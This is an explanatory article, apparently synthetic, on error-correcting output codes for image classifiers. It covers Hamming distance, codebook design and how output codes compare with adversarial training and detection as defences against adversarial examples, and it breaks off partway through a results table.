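# Error-correcting output codes as a defence for classifiers, and how they differ from detecting adversarial examples

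## Classifiers, adversarial examples and error-correcting codes

An error-correcting output code is a way of building a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. Each class has its own string of bits, called a codeword. A neural network predicts the bits, and the classifier returns the class whose codeword is nearest to the predicted string. If the codewords differ from one another in enough places, the classifier still returns the right class when a few bits are wrong. Machine-learning researchers first used these codes to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. They later proposed them as a defence against adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them.

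Other defences don't try to label an altered input correctly. A detector, for example, may refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious. Correcting and refusing both come from the theory of codes for unreliable telephone lines and computers, where the same spare bits can be used either to correct errors or to detect them.

### From an image to a class

A neural network takes in an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, holds 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per picture. The network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. The last layer keeps negative results and produces one number, called a logit,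 for each class. Logits have no fixed scale, so a logit is meaningful only in comparison with the others for the same image.

The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into class probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one for any image. The classifier then returns the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

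Training compares these probabilities with a target, usually a one-hot label, which has a 1 in the position of the true class and a 0 everywhere else. For the second of three classes, the label is 0 1 0. A loss function measures how far the output is from the target. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a one-hot label is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 1.41 if the second is. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

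### Adversarial examples and threat models

An attacker can apply the same calculation to the image. They hold the weights fixed, compute how each pixel value affects the loss, and shift the pixels to increase the loss. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples against simple spam filters back to 2004. It dates the gradient method to 2013, when two groups found it independently.

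Carlini and Wagner (2017) give the usual definition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. If a network assigns a natural input x to class l, an adversarial example is an input x′ close to x that the network assigns to a different class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns x′ to any other class, while a targeted attack, which is harder, must produce a specific wrong class that the attacker chose in advance.

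The perturbation budget, written ε, defines "close" as the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every one of the 3,072 numbers by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one value by about half the full range, or all of them by a little over two steps each. Moving every value by eight steps would take an ℓ2 budget of about 1.7. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, accordingly counts ℓ2 at 0.5 as the weaker threat. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm and ε. Both norms also only approximate what matters to a person, which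 is whether the two pictures look alike.

The budget is one part of a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats it as part of the defence. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or too easy to refute. For example, an attacker who may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck will defeat any classifier, so the attack shows nothing about how robust a particular classifier is.

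Evaluations differ most in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send in inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attacks can still succeed because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The attacker trains a substitute network, uses full access to it to create adversarial examples, and tries them on the real target.

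In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. An attacker with full access to a model's weights can still run a standard attack that ignores the defence, and a good score against such an attack is weak evidence that the defence works. Carlini and Wagner rank the attacker who is unaware of the defence as the weakest, one that any defence should withstand easily. NIST warns that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke them.

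The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then moves the image back inside the perturbation budget.

### Adversarial training

The best-tested defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

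min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its true class, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the most damaging allowed change, while in the outer part the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even after that change. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels.

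PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues tested it by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and so a network trained against PGD would resist such attacks in general. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried.

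Results have improved much since then. Bunzel collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The leaderboard tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked images correctly. The averages across all 98 models are 87.49% and 53.44%.

Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5%, and the robust models average 12 points less. Some of this shortfall comes from weaker architectures, and the average gap shrinks to 7.6 points when Bunzel compares each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. Adversarial training is the standard against which other defences are compared, and Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying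 Them*, called it the only empirical defence that had stood the test of time.

Adversarial training keeps the one-hot label and changes the images. An output code changes the label.

### Sending bits over a noisy channel

Suppose a sender wants to transmit one bit over a line that sometimes flips bits. The simplest protection is to send 000 for 0 and 111 for 1, and have the receiver take a majority vote. The vote corrects a single flip, since 010 still has more zeros than ones. Two flips give the wrong answer, so if 000 arrives as 110, the receiver reads it as 1. The receiver can see that the bits disagree, but can't tell whether 110 was sent as 000 and flipped twice or sent as 111 and flipped once. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay considers a line that flips each bit with probability 0.1. The vote fails when two or three bits flip, which happens with probability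 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The error rate falls from 10% to about 3%, but the sender transmits three times as many bits. To reduce it to one error in 10¹⁵, the sender would have to repeat each bit about 60 times.

The 3% figure assumes that the flips are independent. If whatever damages the first bit tends to damage the second as well, double flips become much more common and the vote helps less. An opponent who can choose the flips will choose two, however unlikely that is by chance. A guarantee that holds in that case has to depend on how many bits are wrong, not on how likely the errors are. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) supplied the geometry for such a guarantee.

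Hamming pictured strings of n bits as the corners of a cube in n dimensions, where flipping one bit moves along one edge. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, which is also the fewest edges on a path between them. A code is a selection of corners, called codewords, and its minimum distance d is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of them. The threefold repetition code has the codewords 000 and 111, which are opposite corners of a three-dimensional cube, so d = 3.

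A code with minimum distance d can detect up to d − 1 wrong bits. Errors go undetected only if they turn one codeword into another, and that takes at least d flips.

Correction requires more than detection, because the receiver has to work out which codeword was sent. The ball of radius t around a codeword contains every string within t flips of it. If no two balls overlap, a string with at most t wrong bits lies in exactly one ball, and the centre of that ball is the codeword that was sent. If two balls shared a string, at most t flips would lead from one centre to that string and at most t more to the other centre, so the two codewords would be at most 2t apart. The balls are therefore separate as long as 2t is less than d. The largest whole number t that satisfies this is ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

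No decoder can beat that limit. If two codewords differ in exactly d bits, flipping half of those bits in the first codeword, rounded up if d is odd, gives a string at least as close to the second codeword as to the first. The string could also have come from the second codeword with no more errors, so a decoder cannot tell from the string alone which codeword it came from.

One-hot labels are also a code, but a poor one. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, by Dietterich and Bakiri, pointed out that any two of them differ in exactly two positions, so d = 2. A code with this distance can detect one error but correct none. With ten classes, for example, the label of the fourth is 0001000000. If the 1 changes to a 0, the string is all zeros and is one flip away from every class. If another position changes to a 1, as in 0001010000, the string is one flip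 away from two classes. In both cases the error is detectable, but the original class cannot be recovered. An ordinary softmax classifier does not use even this error detection, because it picks the class with the highest probability, which always corresponds to a valid one-hot label. Dietterich and Bakiri proposed longer codewords that lie further apart.

### Repairing a message or refusing it

Hamming came to error-correcting codes through machines that could detect errors but not correct them. Bell Telephone Laboratories had built two relay computers, with 8,900 relays between them, that suffered two or three relay failures a day. Built-in checks caught these failures, so no undetected errors got into the results. But the machines ran unattended at night and over weekends, and a detected failure often stopped the calculation. Stopping does little harm when somebody is there to run the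 job again or resend the message, but otherwise correcting the error justifies the extra bits it requires.

Correcting errors and detecting them both rely on the minimum distance d between codewords. Hamming noted that a designer can give up some correction for more detection, and used d = 5 as an example. The designer picks a correction radius t, the largest number of wrong bits the decoder will correct, and has the decoder reject any string further than t from every codeword.

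| Correction radius t | Wrong bits always repaired | Wrong bits always refused | Fewest wrong bits that can give a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 2 | none | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| 0 | none | 1 to 4 | 5 |

The last column is d − t, the smallest number of bit errors that can produce a wrong answer. Correcting one more bit lowers this number by one, because the balls around the codewords grow and fewer errors are needed to land in the wrong one.

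With some codes, the decoder never has a string to refuse. Hamming's seven-bit code has 16 codewords and d = 3. A ball of radius 1 around a codeword holds eight strings, the codeword and its seven neighbours. These balls don't overlap, so together they contain 16 × 8 = 128 strings, which is every seven-bit string. A decoder with t = 1 therefore always finds a codeword within reach, and always decodes a string with two wrong bits to the wrong message. Hamming fixed this by adding an eighth bit that makes the total number of 1s even. This raises d to 4, so any two wrong bits produce a string that the decoder can refuse.

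For a classifier, repair means returning a class, and refusal means giving an answer that names no class, which Tramèr writes as ⊥. The two can be compared using Tramèr's scoring, which counts either the correct class or ⊥ as a success on an altered image. On an unaltered image, only the correct class counts, so a system cannot score well by rejecting everything.

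## How classes become codewords and outputs are decoded

Dietterich and Bakiri proposed output codes to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) attribute the method to a 1991 paper by the pair. Dietterich and Bakiri submitted their full account in August 1994 and the journal published it in January 1995, so later papers cite it with either year.

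Giving each class a string of bits was already an established idea. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, used strings whose bits had meanings. Dietterich and Bakiri illustrate this kind of code with six bits for handwritten digits, such as "contains a vertical line" and "contains a closed curve". These bits are easy to interpret, but the strings often differ in only a few places. The digits 4 and 5 differ only in the bit for a curve open to the left, so an error in that bit turns one into the other.

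Dietterich and Bakiri instead chose strings that were far apart. They compared learning to a noisy channel in which the message is the class of a new input. Poorly chosen features, too few training examples and flaws in the learning algorithm all corrupt the message. If the class is encoded as a long codeword, and a separate classifier predicts each bit, the receiver may be able to correct the errors.

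### A seven-bit codebook for four classes

This example uses four of the classes in CIFAR-10: aeroplane (A), bird (B), cat (C) and dog (D). There are seven ways to split them into two groups, and this codebook has one column for each.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (aeroplane) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B (bird) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C (cat) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
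| D (dog) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two rows differ in exactly four places. The minimum distance d is therefore 4, and nearest-codeword decoding always corrects one wrong bit.

Each column defines a yes-or-no task for one bit classifier. The first must output 1 for aeroplanes and cats and 0 for birds and dogs. The fourth must output 1 only for dogs, and the sixth for everything except aeroplanes. All seven train on the same images, each using the bits in its own column as labels, so the targets for a photograph of a cat are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The bit classifiers can be seven separate networks or seven output units of one network. Philippon and Gagné use separate networks and train each with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the output has the right sign and is at least 1 away from zero.

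To classify a new photograph, the program runs all seven bit classifiers, joins their answers into a string and counts the places where the string differs from each row. Suppose the photograph shows an aeroplane and only the sixth bit classifier gets it wrong. The string is then 1010111, which differs from A in one place and from B, C and D in three, so the program returns "aeroplane".

With two wrong bits, the result depends on which two. Of the 21 possible pairs, six still leave A as the nearest row and the other 15 produce a tie. For instance, if bits 1 and 6 are wrong, the string 0010111 is at distance 2 from A, B and D. Dietterich and Bakiri break ties in favour of the class that comes first in the list, so when there is a tie, the order of the list determines whether the program classifies this photograph correctly.

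### Soft decoding

Counting wrong bits ignores how sure each bit classifier was. An output just over the threshold counts as much as one close to certainty. Soft decoding uses the outputs before anything rounds them to 0 or 1. The version that matters most for the later work on robustness comes from 2019, when Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, gave class k the probability

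p(k) = max(σ(z)·C_k, 0) / Σ_i max(σ(z)·C_i, 0)

Here z is the list of raw outputs, one for each of the N bits, σ squeezes each output into a fixed range, and C_k is the codeword of class k. The dot product multiplies σ(z) and C_k position by position and adds up the products, which measures their correlation, or how well they agree. The maximum replaces negative correlations with zero, because a probability cannot be negative. Dividing by the sum over all classes makes the probabilities add up to one.

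Verma and Swami write most of their codewords with −1 in place of 0, and for these σ is tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. For codewords of 0s and 1s they use the logistic function, which ranges from 0 to 1, so the maximum in the formula has no effect. With one-hot codewords and softmax as σ, the formula reduces to an ordinary softmax classifier.

When every output is exactly −1 or 1, a string that differs from a length-N codeword in h places has a correlation of N − 2h with it. The nearest codeword therefore has the highest correlation, so soft and hard decoding agree. They can disagree when the outputs are less certain.

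In the example, suppose the sixth output varies and the other six each match A with a strength of 0.9. If the sixth output is −0.9, it matches A too. The correlation with A is 6.3, the other three correlations are negative, and A gets a probability of 1. If the sixth output has the wrong sign but is small, at 0.2, the correlation is 5.2 with A and 0.2 with each of the others, so A gets about 0.90. If it has the wrong sign and is large, at 0.9, the correlations are 4.5 and 0.9, and A gets 0.625. Hard decoding treats the last two cases as the same string, 1010111.

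Soft decoding can also settle ties. If bits 1 and 6 are wrong with a strength of only 0.2, and the other five are right with a strength of 0.9, A gets a probability of about 0.61 and B and D get about 0.19 each. The formula fails for the string 1111000. This string is at least four bits away from every row, so all four correlations are negative and the formula divides zero by zero.

Dietterich and Bakiri had used a soft rule from the start. They read each output as the probability that the bit is 1, added up the absolute differences between these probabilities and the bits of each codeword, and returned the class with the smallest total. This ranks the classes in the same order as the correlation does if the outputs are rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

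They also used these totals to measure confidence, by taking the gap between the totals for the nearest and second-nearest codewords. For a perfect A in the example, the gap is 4, and for 1010111 it is 2. A program that reads postcodes could then pass the envelopes with small gaps to a person. When Dietterich and Bakiri set aside the least confident answers, accuracy on the rest generally rose, as expected if the gap reflects confidence. The longest codes did not work best for this purpose. On the NETtalk task, the accuracy of networks with a 159-bit code fell when they rejected a large share of the inputs, while with a 61-bit code it kept rising to 100%, a difference Dietterich and Bakiri could not explain.

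### What the codes did for ordinary accuracy

With decision trees, the codes were significantly more accurate than a single multiclass tree on six of eight datasets, and not significantly different on the other two. On NETtalk, where the classifier chooses a sound and a stress for each letter, the trees got 74.3% of the letters right with an output code, 70.0% as a single tree and 68.6% with one tree per class. Neural networks gained less. The codes were significantly more accurate than one output per class on three of five datasets, and on NETtalk they got 74.9% of the letters right, against 72.9%. In letter recognition with all 16,000 training examples, one output per class was very slightly more accurate than the codes.

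The improvement required much larger models, because an arbitrary split, such as aeroplanes and cats against birds and dogs, is usually harder to learn than a single class against the rest, and a long code needs many such splits. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, a 207-bit code produced trees with 332,383 leaves in total, compared with 2,353 for the single multiclass tree.

Dietterich and Bakiri also could not explain why the method worked as well as it did. An error-correcting code helps if errors in different bits are roughly independent. But the bit classifiers are all trained with the same algorithm on the same data, so one would expect them to fail on the same inputs. Dietterich and Bakiri called this the key open problem.

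### Separating rows and columns

Dietterich and Bakiri asked for codebooks whose rows are far apart and whose columns are too. The distance between rows determines how many wrong bits a codebook can correct, while the distance between columns affects how likely it is that many bits go wrong together.

Repeating every column of the example gives a 14-bit codebook with d = 8, which can correct any three wrong bits. But a deterministic learning algorithm given the same task twice produces the same bit classifier twice, so both copies make the same mistakes. One mistake now makes two bits wrong, and two mistakes make four bits wrong, so the longer codebook still guarantees the correction of only one mistake, as the original did.

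A column's complement is redundant for the same reason. The columns 0101 and 1010 describe the same split with the labels swapped, and the decision-tree program that Dietterich and Bakiri used builds an identical tree for both. A column of all 0s or all 1s is also useless, because it separates no classes. With k classes there are 2^k possible columns. Removing the two constant columns and one from each complementary pair leaves 2^(k−1) − 1, which is 7 for four classes, 15 for five and 511 for ten. Three classes leave only 3, which are the columns of the one-hot code. A codebook that uses every available column is called an exhaustive code, and the example above is the exhaustive code for four classes.

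Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, quantified how the distance d between codewords reduces error on ordinary inputs. They modelled each bit classifier as the best possible one plus random noise, and measured the excess error, which is the amount by which the whole system's error rate exceeds the lowest rate any classifier could reach. If the noise is independent from bit to bit, the excess error is at most (M − 1)·exp(−κd), where M is the number of classes and κ is larger when the bits are less noisy and the right class is clearer. For codebooks in general, this bound needs a condition on the class probabilities. Conversely, they proved that if the codewords of the two most likely classes stay within a fixed distance of each other, some excess error remains however many bits the codebook has.

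In tests on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the shortest possible codebook for 256 classes misclassified 87.1% of the images. It has 8 bits, and some of its codewords differ in only one of them (d = 1). A codebook with one column for every pair of classes, which makes 32,640 columns and d = 508, misclassified 12.8%. An ordinary multiclass classifier trained on the same features misclassified 15.6%.

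But the gain levels off as the distance d grows. On eight CIFAR-10 classes, the excess error fell from 4.4 percentage points at d = 1 to less than a tenth of a point at d ≈ 38. On CIFAR-100, which has finer classes, Kumoi and colleagues compared two codebooks, and the one with 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance of the other had an error rate 0.2 points higher.

Shared errors are the likely reason. If a photograph of a dog looks a little like a cat, every bit classifier whose task involves cats tends to err in the same way, and adding more columns does not average the error out. Kumoi and colleagues proved that this kind of noise limits the effective distance for any codebook. When they repeated the CIFAR-100 comparison with known class probabilities, this noise accounted for most of the correlation between the bit classifiers. In their model, an error common to all the bits is harmless if every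 codeword has the same number of 1s, because it then changes every class's score by the same amount.

### Plotkin's bound and Hadamard codes

For M classes and N bits, Plotkin's bound limits the minimum distance to

d ≤ ⌊(N/2) · M/(M − 1)⌋

A column with m ones and M − m zeros separates m(M − m) pairs of classes, which is at most M²/4, with equality when the column is evenly balanced. Over N columns, the distances between all pairs of rows therefore add up to at most N·M²/4. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the average distance is at most (N/2)·M/(M − 1). The smallest distance is a whole number no larger than this average.

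For four classes and seven bits, the formula gives ⌊3.5 × 4/3⌋ = ⌊4.67⌋ = 4, so no seven-bit codebook for four classes has a larger minimum distance than the example. A direct count also gives 4. Three of the example's columns split the classes two against two, and each separates four pairs. The other four columns set one class against three, and each separates three pairs. The total is 24 separations, or 4 for each of the six pairs of classes.

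With many classes, the bound on minimum distance is close to N/2, so decoding is guaranteed to correct errors in at most about a quarter of the bits. One-hot labels have a distance of only 2, far below the bound, which is 5 for ten classes and ten bits.

Hadamard codes reach the bound by construction. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The correlation between any two rows is therefore zero, which makes them orthogonal. For sizes that are powers of two, we can build the matrix by arranging four copies of a smaller Hadamard matrix in a square and reversing the signs in the bottom right copy. Starting from a single 1, two rounds produce a matrix with four rows. If we write 0 for 1 and 1 for −1, the rows are 0000, 0101, 0011 and 0110.

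The first column is the same in every row, so a bit classifier would learn nothing from it. Kumoi and colleagues delete it, which leaves M codewords of M − 1 bits at a distance of M/2 from one another, the maximum that Plotkin's bound allows. For four classes the codewords are 000, 101, 011 and 110, which are also the first three bits of D, A, B and C in the example. Because these shortened codewords are only 2 bits apart, they cannot correct any errors.

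The four rows of the example all belong to the Hadamard code for eight classes, which has seven bits and d = 4. The example could therefore include four more classes without using more bits. Their codewords would be 0000000, 1011010, 0111100 and 1101001, and any two rows would still differ in four bits.

Verma and Swami also chose Hadamard codes because a class should get a probability of 1 when the network outputs its codeword exactly. Hadamard rows are orthogonal, so such an output has zero correlation with every other codeword, and the other classes get no probability. If the rows correlated positively, other classes would get some probability even for a perfect output. Hadamard matrices with more than two rows exist only in sizes divisible by four, so there is none with ten rows for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Verma and Swami instead use the first ten rows of the 16-row matrix. Any two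 of these rows differ in 8 bits, which is again the largest minimum distance that Plotkin's bound allows for ten classes and 16 bits.

### Random and optimised codebooks

A designer can also draw the bits at random. Two random strings of N bits differ in N/2 places on average, which is close to the highest average distance that Plotkin's argument allows. The minimum distance is usually much smaller. Ten random strings of 20 bits form 45 pairs, and the closest pair typically differs in only about five bits.

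Designers therefore usually improve on purely random codebooks. Dietterich and Bakiri started from random rows, found the two closest rows and the two columns nearest to being identical or complementary, and changed the four bits where they cross. They repeated this until nothing improved. Philippon and Gagné draw rows one at a time and discard any that falls too close to an earlier one. Their 16-bit codebook for ten classes has a minimum distance of 8, the same as the Hadamard rows. They also require each pair of columns to differ for at least three of the ten classes, even after one is inverted. Other designers take codewords from algebraic families such as Reed–Muller codes, or let the network learn the codebook during training.

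In *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification* (2021), Gupta and Amin try to find the best possible codebook. They start from the exhaustive code and give each column a variable that is 1 if the column is in the codebook and 0 if it isn't. A solver then maximises the smallest distance between rows, subject to a limit on the number of columns and a ban on pairs of columns that are too alike. With ten classes there are 511 columns and 11,475 forbidden pairs, and with 18 classes there are 616 million forbidden pairs. To avoid a separate condition for every pair, Gupta and Amin find groups of columns that all conflict with one another and let the solver choose at most one column from each group. This cuts the number of conditions from 11,475 to 695 for ten classes, and from 616 million to about 1.1 million for 18.

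Unlike a random search, an integer program can also show how far a solution is from the best possible one. For ten classes and 20 bits, the solver found a codebook with d = 10 and proved that no codebook satisfying the conditions has a larger distance, although Plotkin's bound would allow 11. For 13 to 18 classes, the best codebook it found in half an hour was one or two bits short of the proven limit. Above 18 classes, Gupta and Amin gave the solver only about 2,000 randomly sampled columns, and with 50 classes and 100 bits it reached a distance of 44, where the bound is 51. They later used a different formulation for larger codebooks in *Scalable design of Error-Correcting Output Codes using Discrete Optimization with Graph Coloring*.

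Optimising the codebook made little difference to accuracy on ordinary images. Gupta and Amin trained a separate network for each column and compared their optimised codebook with a dense random one, in which every class takes part in every column. On CIFAR-10, the optimised codebook was 76.25% accurate and the random one 75.47%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figures were 98.84% and 98.8%. Gupta and Amin acknowledge that a single ordinary network reaches around 95% on CIFAR-10, so their results are only useful for comparing codebooks.

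They then attacked the same networks, which had no adversarial training, using white-box PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, for 30 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST. The attack targeted the same differentiable class scores the classifier used for prediction. For comparison, they put the optimised codebook into the last layer of a single network of similar capacity. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Data and budget ε | Optimised codebook, separate networks | Dense random codebook, separate networks | Optimised codebook, one network |
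|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 24.04% | 24.2% | 15.46% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 19.24% | 12.79% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.48% | 11.63% | 0.27% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 83.6% | 84.08% | 70.29% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 29.96% | 43.54% | 2.19% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4.81% | 16.34% | 0.0% |

The optimised codebook does better than the random one on CIFAR-10 at the two larger budgets, but worse on MNIST. Gupta and Amin suggest that the random codebook benefited from its uneven distances, which range from 8 to 14, while every pair of codewords in theirs is exactly 10 apart. A designer could exploit this by assigning the codewords that are farthest apart to the classes that are easiest to confuse, but it isn't clear how much that would help. When Dietterich and Bakiri shuffled the codewords among the classes of NETtalk five times, the accuracy of their trees stayed between 73.3% and 73.8%, though they only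 tested ordinary inputs.

Separate networks seem to matter more than the choice between these two codebooks. The single network used the same codewords as the optimised ensemble but lost almost all its accuracy at 8/255. Separate networks were not enough without distance between codewords, since an ensemble of ten networks trained on one-hot labels scored 0.0% at the same budget.

All these figures are upper limits on robustness, because Gupta and Amin tested only PGD and left other attacks to future work. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops from 76% to 24% at the smallest budget but oddly falls by fewer than eight more points as the budget quadruples, which may mean that the attack failed to use the larger budget. Even at face value, the 16.48% accuracy at the largest budget is far below what the most robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard reach at that budget.

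## Why redundant outputs should make a classifier harder to fool

An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier by pushing one wrong logit above the right one. With an output code, a single small change to the image has to flip several bits. Each bit classifier learns to split the classes differently, so a change that misleads one won't necessarily mislead the others.

### The bit-flip guarantee

Suppose the bit classifiers get every bit right on an unaltered image, so that their output is exactly the codeword of the true class. Suppose also that no change within the perturbation budget ε flips more than m of those bits. After any allowed change, the output is at most m places away from the right codeword. By Hamming's argument, that codeword is still the nearest if

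m ≤ ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

The decoded class then cannot change, whatever search method the attacker uses. If e bits are already wrong on the unaltered image, they count towards the number of errors the code can correct, and the condition becomes e + m ≤ ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋.

A proof about single bits can therefore become a proof about the class. The 16-bit codebook that Verma and Swami use for CIFAR-10 has d = 8, so it corrects any three wrong bits. If 13 of the 16 classifiers give the right bit for every image within the budget, the class is safe even if the other three are wrong. The class can also be safe when an attacker can flip each of the 16 bits separately, as long as no single change to the image flips more than three of them.

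This guarantee is for hard decoding; soft decoding can fail with fewer wrong bits. In the seven-bit codebook for four classes, the codewords for aeroplane and bird differ in bits 1, 2, 5 and 6, and hard decoding corrects any single error. Suppose an attack on a photograph of an aeroplane leaves bits 1, 2 and 5 right with a strength of 0.2, and makes bit 6 wrong with a strength of 0.9. If the other three bits are right with a strength of 0.9, the correlation is 2.4 with aeroplane and 3.0 with bird. Soft decoding returns "bird", although only one bit is wrong.

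Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *HiER-BLS*, give a condition under which errors in a classifier's stored weights leave its prediction unchanged, and the same geometry applies to altered images. The outputs form a point in a space with one dimension per bit, and two classes tie at each decoding boundary. The predicted class stays the same if the point moves less than its distance to the nearest boundary. Two codewords of 1s and −1s that differ in d places are 2√d apart, and the boundary lies halfway between them, so an output that exactly matches one of them is √d from that boundary. An output of weak bits can be much closer to a boundary.

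### What the guarantee leaves open

The minimum distance d is measured in output bits and ε in changes to pixels, so the codebook doesn't limit how many bits a small change to the image can flip.

A codebook by itself does not make a classifier harder to fool. For example, every bit classifier could run a copy of the same easily fooled classifier and output one bit of the codeword for its answer. If the copies classify an image as "cat", the bits form the codeword for cat. The output is always an exact codeword, so the decoder never has anything to correct, however large the minimum distance d is. An image change that turns "cat" into "dog" in the copied classifier flips every bit in which the two codewords differ, which is at least d bits, so the coded classifier is exactly as easy to fool as the ordinary one.

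In a single network with many outputs, all the outputs depend on the same final layer of features. If a small change to the image makes the features of a cat resemble those of a dog, many bits can flip together. Dietterich and Bakiri relied on the bit classifiers making roughly independent errors. On ordinary images, that depends on how the classifiers happen to err, but an attacker searches for images on which many of them err together.

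### Uncertainty, distance and separate networks

Verma and Swami gave three reasons why output codes should nevertheless make a classifier more robust, one of which concerns the decoder. Softmax gives an uncertain answer between two classes only when their logits are nearly equal, so almost every combination of logits produces a confident answer, including those an attacker creates. Their correlation formula, which replaces softmax, gives uncertain answers for more of these combinations.

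With two classes, one-hot codewords and logits of 5 and −5, softmax and the correlation formula both give the first class a probability above 0.99. If an attacker raises the second logit to 10, softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.993. The correlation formula gives each class about 0.5, because the logistic function maps both logits to just under 1. According to Verma and Swami, an attacker facing this formula must raise one logit and lower the other to get a confident wrong answer, and fewer changes to the image can do both.

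The benefit is smaller than this suggests. The logistic function preserves order, so with one-hot codewords the class with the highest logit still wins, and the attack in the example still succeeds, only with less confidence. The uncertain region also covers only cases where both logits are high. If the attacker leaves the second logit at −5 and lowers the first to −10, the correlation formula gives the second class 0.993, just as softmax does.

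Another reason is the distance between codewords, which increases how far the logits have to move before the class changes. Verma and Swami connect this to the image with a standard approximation. If δx is a small change to the image and δz the resulting change to the logits, then

δz ≈ J·δx, and so ‖δz‖ ≤ ‖J‖·‖δx‖

The matrix J describes how strongly each logit responds to each pixel, and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a change in the input. If the attacker needs a larger δz and ‖J‖ stays the same, they also need a larger δx. Most defences try to reduce ‖J‖, whereas an output code increases the δz that the attacker needs. Verma and Swami found that ‖J‖ was similar with and without a code in the networks they trained on several datasets, but the codebook does not guarantee this.

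Their remaining reason is that separate networks make the bit errors less correlated. Gradient-based attacks exploit correlation automatically, because the loss usually rises fastest in directions that move several logits at once. Verma and Swami therefore divide the bits among networks that share no weights, with four networks each predicting four bits of a 16-bit code. Because these networks learn different tasks, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, their errors should be less alike.

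Suppose, as a simple model, that each bit responds to one direction of change in the image, and a step of length 1 in that direction flips it. With a minimum distance of d = 8 between codewords, the attacker must flip at least four bits. If all four respond to the same direction, one step of length 1 flips them all, and the code adds no protection. If the four directions are at right angles, the attacker needs a step of length √4 = 2, so the code doubles the ℓ2 size of the change required.

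Under an ℓ∞ budget, even this gain can disappear. If each bit depends on its own set of pixels, the attacker can change all four sets at once without changing any pixel by more than it takes to flip one bit.

### The first results

Verma and Swami tested these ideas by adding them one at a time and attacking each version with white-box PGD. They compared the results with those of networks that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under attack.

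| Design | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one-hot labels, one network | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Logistic decoder, one-hot labels, one network | 9.3% | 6.0% |
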